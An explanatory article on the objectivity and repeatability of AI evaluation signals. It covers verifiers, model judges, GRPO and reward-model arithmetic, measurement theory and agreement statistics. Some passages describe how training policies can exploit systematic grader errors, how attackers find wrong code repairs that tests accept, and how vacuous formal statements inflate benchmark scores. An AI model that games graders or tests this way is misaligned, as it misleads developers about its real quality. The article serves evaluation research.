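# Objectivity and repeatability of the evaluation signals used to train and test AI

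## What is an evaluation signal, and how does it train a model?

An evaluation signal is a score or verdict on an AI system's output, which developers use to train the system or to decide how good it is. It may be a program's verdict on whether an answer matches an answer key, a doctor's mark out of ten for medical advice, or another model's choice between two draft emails. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, first learn to continue text from an enormous body of writing. Much of their later development depends on evaluation signals, so faults in the scoring can carry over into the model.

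Marking is objective to the extent that the verdict depends on the output and the stated standard, not on who or what applies the standard. It is repeatable to the extent that the same grader gives the same score when scoring the same output again under the same conditions. Marking can have one of these properties without the other. For example, an editor with settled private tastes may give the same verdict on a story every time, even though no other editor would agree.

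### Programs, people and models as graders

A grader is whatever produces the signal. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, sorts graders into code, people and models.

When a task has a checkable result, a program grades the model's answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, gives two typical examples. For a maths problem, the model must put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a rule compares the answer with a reference. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the model's code against test cases. A grader that returns a right-or-wrong verdict like this is called a verifier. Verifiers are fast and cheap to run, but small differences in how an answer is written can cause errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that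 a program that matches strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

People grade responses when quality is harder to define. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Human grading is slow and expensive, but developers still use it to check the other graders.

A model judge is a language model that developers have prompted or trained to grade outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints a well-known judge prompt, which tells the model to compare two answers to a user's question, ignore their order and length, be "as objective as possible", and end with a code for the winner or a tie. Model judges can grade far more free-form text than any panel of people could. But their verdicts can vary from run to run, and Anthropic warns that a vague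 rubric (the written grading criteria) makes them inconsistent.

One task can need several graders. In Anthropic's example of a customer-service agent handling a refund, a program checks the database to see whether the refund went through, and a model judge grades whether the agent "showed empathy for customer's frustration". The database check settles whether the refund went through, but two careful readers could disagree about whether the agent showed empathy.

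Developers use the verdicts to test and train models. In testing, they collect verdicts on a fixed set of tasks and report a summary, usually the share the system passed. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, gives an AI agent a real problem report from a Python project and then runs the project's tests on the agent's repair. The repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. In training, developers use the verdicts to change the model's behaviour. A grading mistake in testing distorts only the reported result, but the same mistake in training changes the model.

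### From verdicts to a changed model

Reinforcement learning uses verdicts to adjust the model being trained, which researchers call the policy. The policy's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each response to a prompt is. Training changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. A common algorithm for doing this with language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and then used for R1.

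A round of GRPO starts with a prompt, such as a competition maths problem. The policy writes a group of responses to it, which differ because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a list of weighted possibilities. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every training step. A grader then gives each response a reward r, the number that training is meant to increase. A simple verifier sets r to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

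The training program next works out how each response compares with the others in its group. This quantity is the advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. A response has a positive advantage if its reward is above that mean and a negative advantage if it is below.

Finally the program updates the policy. Lambert reduces the core of the update to a product:

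change in weights ∝ A × gradient of the log-probability of the response

The gradient is the direction in which the weights must move to make that response more probable. The weights move in that direction if the advantage A is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the size of A determines how strongly. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a muddled argument ends in a right answer, the muddled argument becomes more probable too. Training limits these changes in two ways. Once a favoured response has become more likely by more than a set ratio, that batch stops reinforcing it, and the same holds in reverse for disfavoured responses. There is also a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

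The cycle then repeats with new prompts. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps. Its reward came entirely from rules that checked the answer and the format. Its average accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Lambert reports that newer recipes often run reinforcement learning separately for several skills and then merge the resulting specialists into one model. Kimi K3, for example, combines nine specialists.

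A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the policy writes eight responses and four are right. The rewards are four ones and four zeros, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. Each right response has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each wrong one (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The update pushes four responses up and four down with equal force. Other splits give less even results:

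| Right responses out of 8 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

These figures use the standard deviation as defined in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of responses. Some software divides by one fewer, which changes the ±1 of the even split to ±0.94. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate, along with the small constant that implementers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a group has no spread.

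When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi report that such groups are common even with a correct verifier, and one variant of GRPO discards them. The lone success in the first row gets an advantage more than two and a half times as large as that of a success in a group split evenly between successes and failures. Some researchers therefore leave out the division by the standard deviation. Lambert sees a drawback in leaving it out, because a rare success on a hard problem may be exactly what the policy should learn from.

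The formula contains only r, the recorded reward, so GRPO reinforces whatever the grader accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Many tasks have no answer key, and people often find it easier to choose the better of two replies than to put a number on either. Reinforcement learning still needs a number. Developers get one by training a reward model, usually a language model with an altered final layer that outputs a single score for a response. Its training data are pairs in which a grader has preferred one response to the other, and the usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response i has a hidden score r_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

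P(i over j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises −log P(chosen over rejected), which is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, identifies this as a standard statistical technique, logistic regression, applied to differences in reward.

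Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Adding 100 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measure. The lack of a fixed zero point does not harm GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes any constant.

The comparisons can also come from a model judge. To train a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek's researchers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of responses four times, with the order randomly shuffled. They averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs with a clear gap between the scores, which left 66,000 pairs. These precautions suggest that the model's single judgements were not dependable.

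The Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent judgments but does not distinguish between sources of inconsistency. If i beats j in 73 of 100 comparisons, i's fitted score is about 1 higher than j's, whether every judge's choices vary or 73 judges always choose i and 27 always choose j.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Metrology, the science of measurement, has exact terms for this kind of agreement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains them in its International Vocabulary of Metrology, whose third edition dates from 2008. The draft fourth edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), keeps both terms below and adds a chapter on properties that are categories rather than quantities. This chapter suits a right-or-wrong verdict better than the older language of measured values does.

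Repeatability and reproducibility are both kinds of precision, which JCGM's *2.15 measurement precision* defines as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. Repeatability is precision when the conditions stay the same, and JCGM's *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* lists the conditions to hold fixed. Reproducibility is precision when the conditions change. For JCGM, this means different locations, operators and measuring systems, and the procedures may also differ. An older guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (1994), adds that the reference standard, the conditions of use and the time may vary. The last column of the table gives the equivalent of each condition for a model judge.

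| Condition | Repeatability | Reproducibility | Counterpart for a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | same | may differ | rubric and grading prompt |
| Operator | same | different | team that runs the grading |
| Measuring system | same | different | judge model and its version |
| Operating conditions | same | may differ | sampling settings and software |
| Location | same | different | laboratory or computer |
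| Time | short period | may differ | same day, or months later |

A claim of reproducibility therefore means little unless its author states what changed and what stayed the same. "The judge's scores are reproducible" could mean that the scores stayed the same when the judge ran on another computer, or when another company's model replaced it, which is a far harder test.

The evaluation signal here measures a single output. Anthropic points out that an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. This variation comes from the agent's work and would appear even with a perfect grader. Testing the grader requires grading the same output again, and agreement statistics then quantify how closely the grades match.

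### What a bathroom scale can get wrong

Neither repeatability nor reproducibility guarantees that a score is correct. Suppose a person who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale five times and reads 72.3, 71.8, 72.1, 71.7 and 72.1 kg. The readings agree closely, but all are about 2 kg too high.

NIST divides such an error into systematic error, which is the gap between the true value and the average of infinitely many readings under the same conditions, and random error, which is the gap between that average and one particular reading. If the long-run average is 72.0 kg, the first reading's error of 2.3 kg consists of 2 kg of systematic error and 0.3 kg of random error. Averaging four readings halves the typical random error but doesn't change the 2 kg of systematic error, though someone who knows about it can subtract it.

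Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored, so it depends partly on how much those things differ. Suppose a scale's random error has a standard deviation of 0.25 kg. Among adults whose weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, more than 99.9% of the variance in the readings reflects real differences. If one person's true weight varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.25 kg, only half of the variance in their daily readings reflects real changes. Similarly, a model judge that easily separates good essays from hopeless ones may do badly on the comparisons that GRPO makes, such as between sixteen attempts by one policy at one prompt, because those attempts can be very similar.

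Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. A scale that measures weight perfectly is still a poor guide to body fat. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi argue that if the designer wants sound reasoning, a verifier that accepts a correct final answer reached through flawed steps has accepted a wrong response.

If a scale adds 2 kg to everyone's weight, the error disappears when people are compared with each other, but boots add weight only for those who wear them. If there were a prize for the highest reading, people would soon learn to keep their boots on. Gupta and Joshi, who take their definitions from an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, make the same distinction for verifiers. An error is systematic when it correlates with some feature of the response, such as a certain word or layout, which a policy can learn to produce or avoid. An error is random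 when, given whether the response is truly right or wrong, nothing else about the prompt or the response affects the chance of a mistake, so there is no such feature for the policy to learn.

The analogy with the scale is limited because metrologists generally assume that random errors average out to zero, whereas a verifier's mistake can only lower the score of a right response or raise the score of a wrong one. Describing a verifier's errors therefore requires two rates: the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and the false negative rate, which is the share of right responses it rejects. Youden's index, J, is one minus the sum of the two rates.

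### Varying graders, wrong graders and divided graders

Take a short, correct reply to a medical question, and suppose that a developer collects ten verdicts on it.

A model judge might grade the same response ten times with the same prompt and pass it six times. If the judge's errors are random and it is right more often than wrong, the majority verdict over many gradings will usually be correct.

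Another model judge fails the reply all ten times because it is under a hundred words long, although the rubric covers only correctness. This judge's grades are perfectly repeatable but wrong, and a hundred more gradings would only make the mistake look better supported.

Now suppose ten doctors each grade the reply once. Six pass it because it is accurate and a patient could follow it. Four fail it because it omits a rare side effect. Each doctor would give the same verdict tomorrow, and each has applied their own standard correctly. But their standards differ, so the result of a majority vote depends mostly on which doctors are on the panel.

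The doctors and the inconsistent judge both split six to four. A second round of grading distinguishes them, because each doctor will repeat the same verdict and the judge will change some of its verdicts. Regrading will not reveal the other judge's bias against short replies, so to detect it the developer needs replies whose correctness someone has established by other means.

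## What makes an evaluation signal objective?

A verdict can count as objective because competent judges agree on it, because a fixed procedure produced it and left no room for judgement, or because it matches a fact. If a judge fails every short reply, some people would call its verdicts objective because they are perfectly consistent. Others, who mean something different by the word, would disagree because the verdicts are wrong.

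### Agreement, procedure and fact

Any one of these can hold without the other two. Suppose a student's proof of a theorem has a subtle gap. Five examiners read it separately, use their own judgement, and all pass it. They agree, but they followed no fixed procedure and their verdict is wrong. A sixth examiner spots the gap and fails the proof. That verdict is correct, but it also rests on personal judgement, and the other five examiners disagree with it. The school then replaces its examiners with a program that passes any proof under two pages. Everyone who runs the program gets the same result, but the result is often wrong and no competent examiner would endorse it.

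The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* first discusses objectivity as "faithfulness to facts", meaning that a claim is objective if it correctly describes some part of the world. Checking this requires a separate way to establish the fact, which may not exist. The entry takes an example from Hasok Chang's history of early thermometers. Mercury, air and water thermometers gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points of water, and nobody had a true thermometer to compare them with. Air thermometers agreed best with one another, which was an argument for using air. This made the instrument reliable, but not necessarily the closest to the true temperature. A developer who has no answer key and can only compare several model judges with one another is in much the same position.

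The philosopher Heather Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, calls agreement among competent observers "concordant" objectivity. She warns that it doesn't guarantee truth, because a group can share an illusion, or values that lead all its members to overlook the same thing. She also argues that agreement is worth more when no procedure has forced it. Ten graders who apply the rule "fail any answer without a citation" will agree on nearly every answer, which shows only that the rule is clear. If ten experts reach the same verdicts without a rule, their agreement is better evidence that they are responding to the quality of the answers, because they had many more ways to disagree.

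Douglas calls the fixed-procedure meaning "procedural" objectivity. Her example is a multiple-choice test, where every marker arrives at the same score once the key is made. The examiner still uses judgement, but earlier, when writing the questions and the key. Douglas distinguishes eight senses of objectivity and argues that none reduces to another. The historian Allan Megill distinguishes four in *Rethinking Objectivity*.

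*The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces one version of the procedural ideal, "mechanical objectivity", to the makers of nineteenth-century scientific atlases. Earlier atlas makers had used their experience to select or draw a typical specimen. Their successors distrusted their own judgement and turned to photographs and tracing devices. One of them, Christeller, left the torn edges of tissue samples visible in his pictures to show that he had not retouched them. Daston and Galison write that "nonintervention, not verisimilitude, lay at the heart of mechanical objectivity". Atlas makers often chose a fixed procedure over an accurate picture when they could not have both, and their photographs were often less lifelike than a good drawing.

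In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) explains that people accept this drawback and adopt impersonal rules when they don't trust the experts. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that standardised figures were often misleading and that investors would do better to rely on professional judgement. They largely lost the argument because regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in company accounts without standardised figures.

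Fixed rules do not guarantee a single answer either. Porter describes a fight between two US government agencies over which should build a dam on the Kings River in California. Each had its own method of weighing costs against benefits, and the two methods gave contradictory results. Nineteenth-century actuaries warned that uniform rules of calculation might yield "uniform errors", according to a passage from Porter's book *Trust in Numbers* quoted in Surfing Complexity's *book review trust in numbers* (2024). A fixed grading procedure can produce the same kind of systematic error, because it removes the differences between graders but keeps any mistake in the procedure itself.

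If a verdict depends only on the output and the stated standard, competent graders will agree on it, and a procedure may be able to produce it. Whether the standard identifies good outputs is a question of validity.

### Criteria that developers use

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, listed five properties that make a task easy to train on:

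- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check correlates as closely as possible with the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei reasons that a neural network learns most when training can make many updates and each update carries a lot of information. GRPO, a training algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, shows why agreement and low noise matter. If graders disagree on what a good solution is, the same kind of response gets a positive advantage from one grader and a negative advantage from another, and the updates partly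 cancel. Noise distorts the updates within a single group of responses. Suppose four of eight responses are right, but the verifier mistakenly rejects one of them. The three it accepts each get an advantage of +1.29. The rejected one gets −0.77, so training makes it less probable as strongly as it does the four wrong responses.

Two of Wei's labels are misleading. Wei defines "objective truth" as agreement, but everyone can agree on a wrong answer. "Low noise" refers to the correlation between verdict and quality, which both random and systematic errors weaken, so a perfectly repeatable grader can still fail this criterion.

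Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says it would be hard for a benchmark without the first four properties to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks, and their results can't show how much more slowly AI improves on those.

Developers can test for agreement before they train anything. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that the company is now winding down, advises them to check whether conscientious experts, working independently, converge on the same answers. The experts should have only the instructions and information that the model will have, because colleagues who know their firm's unwritten house style may agree on an answer that no outsider could have guessed. Anthropic proposes a slightly different test, in which two experts in the field should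 independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict.

OpenAI's test requires experts to give the same answer, while Anthropic's requires them to reach the same verdict on a given answer. A task can pass one test and fail the other. Experts given Wei's example, "Name a Dutch soccer player", would name different players but agree on whether any given name was right. Experts asked for the capital of Australia would all say Canberra, but could disagree on whether to accept "Canberra, New South Wales". Only agreement on verdicts matters for grading. Neither test can detect a mistake that all the experts share.

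### Repairing an ambiguous task

Anthropic's example of a faulty task comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs such as building an operating-system kernel. An audit found that a task might ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests passed only if it was in one particular place, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail.

Suppose a task of this kind reads: "Write a script that lists the largest files in a folder." The test runs a file called /app/largest.sh and checks that it prints five names. One experienced engineer saves a script in the home folder and has it print the ten largest files with their sizes. Another saves a script elsewhere and includes files in sub-folders. Both scripts do what the task asked, but both fail the test. Experts would therefore grade them differently depending on whether they used the instruction or the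 test as the standard.

| What the task leaves open | Readings that fit the wording | Words that settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the script goes | home folder, or current folder | "Save it as /app/largest.sh" |
| Which files count | this folder's only, or sub-folders' too | "Ignore sub-folders" |
| How many files to list | one, or ten | "the five largest files" |
| What to print | names, or names with sizes | "names only, one per line, largest first" |

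The repaired task reads: "Write a script that takes a folder as its only argument and prints the names of the five largest files in it. Print names only, one per line, largest first. Ignore sub-folders. Save it as /app/largest.sh." Two engineers would now agree on nearly every submission. They might still disagree when two files tie for fifth place, so the developer should either add a rule for ties or make sure no test folder contains such a tie.

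Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, because a known working answer that passes all the graders shows that the task is solvable and that the graders work. It adds that a task is usually broken if a leading model tries it many times and never passes.

The repaired task gives no credit for clear code, which the second engineer may care about a great deal. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* suggests rewriting the prompt, adding context or splitting the task into clearer parts until experts agree. Here the developer could split the task, using the test to grade what the script does and a rubric to grade its readability.

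### Are automatic checkers objective?

Graders written in code are objective in the procedural sense, and Anthropic lists "objective" among their strengths. But for any checker, someone has to choose the rule for when two answers count as the same. The instructions written for two model judges show how much these rules can differ. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) has its judge accept 2.909 for 32/11, because the two match when rounded to two decimal places, and accept 16 for 16 km. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tells its judge to be strict about numerical values and fail any mismatch. That judge could reasonably fail 2.909, since the decimal expansion of 32/11 is 2.90909… and never ends. An engineer might prefer the lenient rule, and an algebra teacher the strict one.

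A verdict can depend on a chosen standard and still be objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Eiffel Tower, whose height of 324 metres is relative to a unit and to conventions about instruments but doesn't depend on who measures it. Problems arise when people use different standards without stating them.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured how much such choices matter in four widely used checkers of mathematical answers. Xin collected 4,990 reference answers, about 3,000 from existing datasets and 2,000 synthetic. A program then rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or using a different command for a fraction in LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. Since every rewrite is still correct, every rejection is an error, and Xin didn't need a person or another checker to judge the results.

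| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Without the synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek's maths work | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Cascade: text match, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify library, LaTeX setting (default) | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify library, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% |

Each percentage covers only the forms of answer that the checker is meant to handle, so the four checkers were not tested on exactly the same rewrites. Without the synthetic answers, the top two switch places, but the gap between best and worst is still wide. Unlike the others, the cascade never rejected a correct rewrite. Its shortfall came from the 12.7% of correct rewrites on which it crashed, timed out or otherwise returned no verdict.

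The two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of 31,266 rewrites. However, 8,313 of the rewrites are in forms that the plain-expression setting is not meant to handle. Judging by the rejection rates that Xin reports for those forms, they account for nearly half of the conflicting verdicts. On the forms that both settings should handle, the two still differ on roughly 36%. Like the rival agencies on the Kings River, the two settings apply their rules faithfully but contradict each other. Spaces and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, cause 93.0% of the default setting's mistakes. For example, it accepts the LaTeX code for one half but rejects the same code with a full stop after it.

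Xin also tested the checkers on answers that were wrong by exactly one. Three of them rejected all such answers. The cascade rejected all 1,081 that it gave a verdict on when the right answer was below 10,000, but accepted all 206 when the right answer was 10,000 or more. It accepted them because someone chose a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, which lets 10,001 pass for 10,000. That tolerance might be sensible for a measured length, but in a counting problem 10,001 is wrong, and anyone who reruns the cascade will get the same wrong verdict.

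The audit shows that a model that habitually ends its answers with a full stop could lose marks under one setting and keep them under another. It doesn't measure how far off any published benchmark score is, because models don't produce all these rewrites equally often.

### What a passed test or a checked proof establishes

A program that passes its unit tests has produced the expected results on the inputs the test writer thought of. The developer usually wants software that works more broadly, and uses the tests as a proxy for that. Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of the gap between passing tests and working correctly. When researchers increased the number of tests 80-fold on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. Shreshth Rajan's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, used an automated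 attacker to search for incorrect repairs that the tests would accept. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and for 18.4% on its first attempt. Because the attacker was looking for loopholes, these figures don't measure how often an ordinary agent's passing repair is wrong.

Adding tests does not always solve the problem, because the new tests can reject correct programs. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, 15.3% of one group of programs passed the original tests but failed an extended set, and inspection showed that only about half of such programs were wrong. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to close the loopholes, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference repair.

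A proof checked in Lean is about as objective as a verdict can get, but only about the formal statement. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a small trusted program, the kernel, can check line by line. The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original problem, because a person or a model made that translation. Suppose a careless translation of a famous conjecture assumes that a number n is both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such number exists, so any conclusion about n follows, and Lean will accept a trivial proof. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, which reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings include empty statements of this kind, which inflate scores, and unprovable statements, which lower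 them.

### The pull towards what is easy to check

If training works best on tasks that are easy to verify, developers have a reason to neglect other tasks. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks, and finds the prospect exciting. Critics of objective signals can accept this prediction but see it as a drawback, because models would improve faster at competition maths than at giving tactful advice or judging whether an essay is worth reading. OpenAI also steers its customers towards verifiable tasks, recommending against reinforcement fine-tuning if they can't judge the answers with one of the available graders.

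The same thing can happen within a single task. A good answer to a medical question is accurate, clear, suitably cautious and kind. If the grader scores only accuracy, the other qualities can be lost in training because they aren't rewarded. Douglas quotes an earlier remark by Porter that quantification brings order only because it lets people omit much that is hard or unclear.

The evidence that checkable tasks crowd out others is thin. Gupta and Joshi found that most of the training studies in their survey used mathematical tasks. But they were looking for research on verifier errors, which is easiest to do on tasks with right answers, so their sample can't show what companies train on.

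The usual reply is that developers can make more things checkable. Wei notes that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make a hard check easy. Rubrics do the same for open-ended work by dividing a broad quality into narrower questions that experts would answer the same way. For example, experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, so Anthropic suggests checking whether its sources support its claims, whether it includes certain key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative. Anthropic also recommends frequently comparing model judges' scores with those of human experts.

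Recent training results give the reply some support. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers now use rubrics to train models in medicine, science and open-ended writing. Models trained on rubrics written with access to reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, compared with 32.0 for models trained on rubrics written without them. In another study, a judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, but training with it produced better policies.

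Even a careful rubric leaves some judgement to the grader. OpenAI's guide includes a rubric that describes each score from 0 to 1, with worked examples, for answers about a fictional company's security policy. The policy states that customers can get security reports through a portal. One sample answer says the company "may comply with GDPR but does not provide documentation". The guide scores it 0.5, for "partially correct", but another expert could defend 0.25, for "significantly inaccurate", because the second half contradicts the policy.

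A more serious problem is that a response can satisfy every item on a rubric and still be poor. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained models against rubrics. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers had not actually met rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet judges working without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge was applying the rubric properly, so the problem was probably what the rubric left out. This supports the critics' narrower complaint that, although rubrics let developers train on open-ended tasks, the training can still favour the parts of quality that someone managed to write down.

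Panels of experts can catch some of what a rubric misses. According to Douglas, panel members need enough in common to share a standard, but like-minded members may share a bias that none of them notices. A developer can nearly always raise agreement by choosing more similar experts, and the result will look more objective whether or not the verdicts have improved. If the experts disagree because they hold different, defensible standards, rewording the task will produce agreement only by favoring one of those standards.

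## How is the repeatability of a grader measured?

A developer can measure a grader's repeatability by having it score a fixed set of outputs several times and checking how closely each output's scores match. The outputs should resemble those the grader will score in practice.

### Changing one condition at a time

The baseline method is to grade the same work repeatedly with the same rubric, grading prompt, model version and settings. For a model judge, one important setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token; at zero, it always picks the most probable one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of model judges that score essays, compared eleven judges at temperatures of 0.7 and zero. The higher temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the judge. A repeatability figure therefore applies only to the temperature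 used to measure it.

Stored responses can hide all the variation in a grader's answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent repeat requests to several judges through an online service, and at first 99.8% of the repeats came back as exact copies of an earlier reply. Identification codes on the replies showed that the judges looked perfectly consistent because the service had saved their answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, switched this caching off before grading each item three to five times. A similar problem occurs with human graders, who may repeat an old mark if they remember the response. Leaving a few weeks between rounds and shuffling the responses makes this less likely.

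The developer then changes one condition and leaves the rest alone. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) made small edits to the grading prompt, such as misspelling a few words, adding line breaks or replacing verbs with synonyms. It argues that a complete rewrite creates a new measuring instrument, which needs its own baseline. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) kept the code under review fixed and added one irrelevant cue at a time to the judge's prompt. The developer can also grade a pair of responses in both orders, or have another grader score the whole set.

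Changing two conditions at once makes the result hard to interpret. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of responses 50 times, but randomised which response came first. A judge that always picks the first response is completely predictable, yet with the order shuffled it would choose each response about half the time. Yagubyan's results therefore mix run-to-run variation with the effect of order. Running 25 comparisons in each order and analysing each set separately would distinguish the two.

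Even a careful test that varies one condition at a time can miss effects, because the effect of one condition may depend on another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) had several judges score outputs under several prompting strategies. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the choice of strategy for 1.2%, and particular combinations of the two for a further 5.6%. One judge, Gemma 27B, gave much lower scores than the others under the simplest strategy but similar scores under the rest. A developer who tested the strategies on a different judge could easily have missed this. Testing every judge with every prompt would reveal it but require many more gradings.

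### Counting changed verdicts

The right statistic depends on whether the grader gives verdicts or numbers, and on how many graders there are.

| Statistic | Data it suits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | One grader's repeated verdicts on one output | Share of verdicts that differ from the majority |
| Raw agreement | Verdicts from two graders or two runs | Share of outputs that get the same verdict twice |
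| Cohen's kappa | Verdicts from two graders or two runs | Agreement beyond what chance would produce |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Verdicts or scores from any number of graders, even with gaps | Disagreement compared with what chance would produce |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Share of the variance that comes from differences between outputs |

The flip rate for one output is

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict / number of gradings)

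If a judge passes a reply six times out of ten, the flip rate is 0.4, but the chance that a new grading differs from the last one is 48%. Two gradings differ if the first is a pass and the second a fail, or the other way round, so the chance is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

When each output is graded only a few times, the measured flip rate tends to understate how inconsistent a judge is. A judge that decides by coin toss has a true flip rate of 0.5. If it grades each output three times, its verdicts will on average be unanimous on a quarter of the outputs and split two to one on the rest, so the measured flip rate will average 0.25. A mean flip rate can also hide how unevenly the instability is spread across outputs. For both of Yagubyan's judges, the mean was more than twice the median, because most verdicts were stable and a minority were close to a coin toss.

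Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two graders, or two runs of one grader, give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even for graders who ignore the outputs. Two graders who each pass 90% of outputs at random will both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that such graders would reach by luck. Suppose graders A and B each mark the same 100 responses:

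| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 responses, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Each grader passes 70%. If they handed out those passes without looking at the responses, they would both pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of them and both fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which gives a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa is then

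κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The graders achieved about half of the agreement available beyond chance. Researchers often describe such values with a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.52 counts as "moderate". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary.

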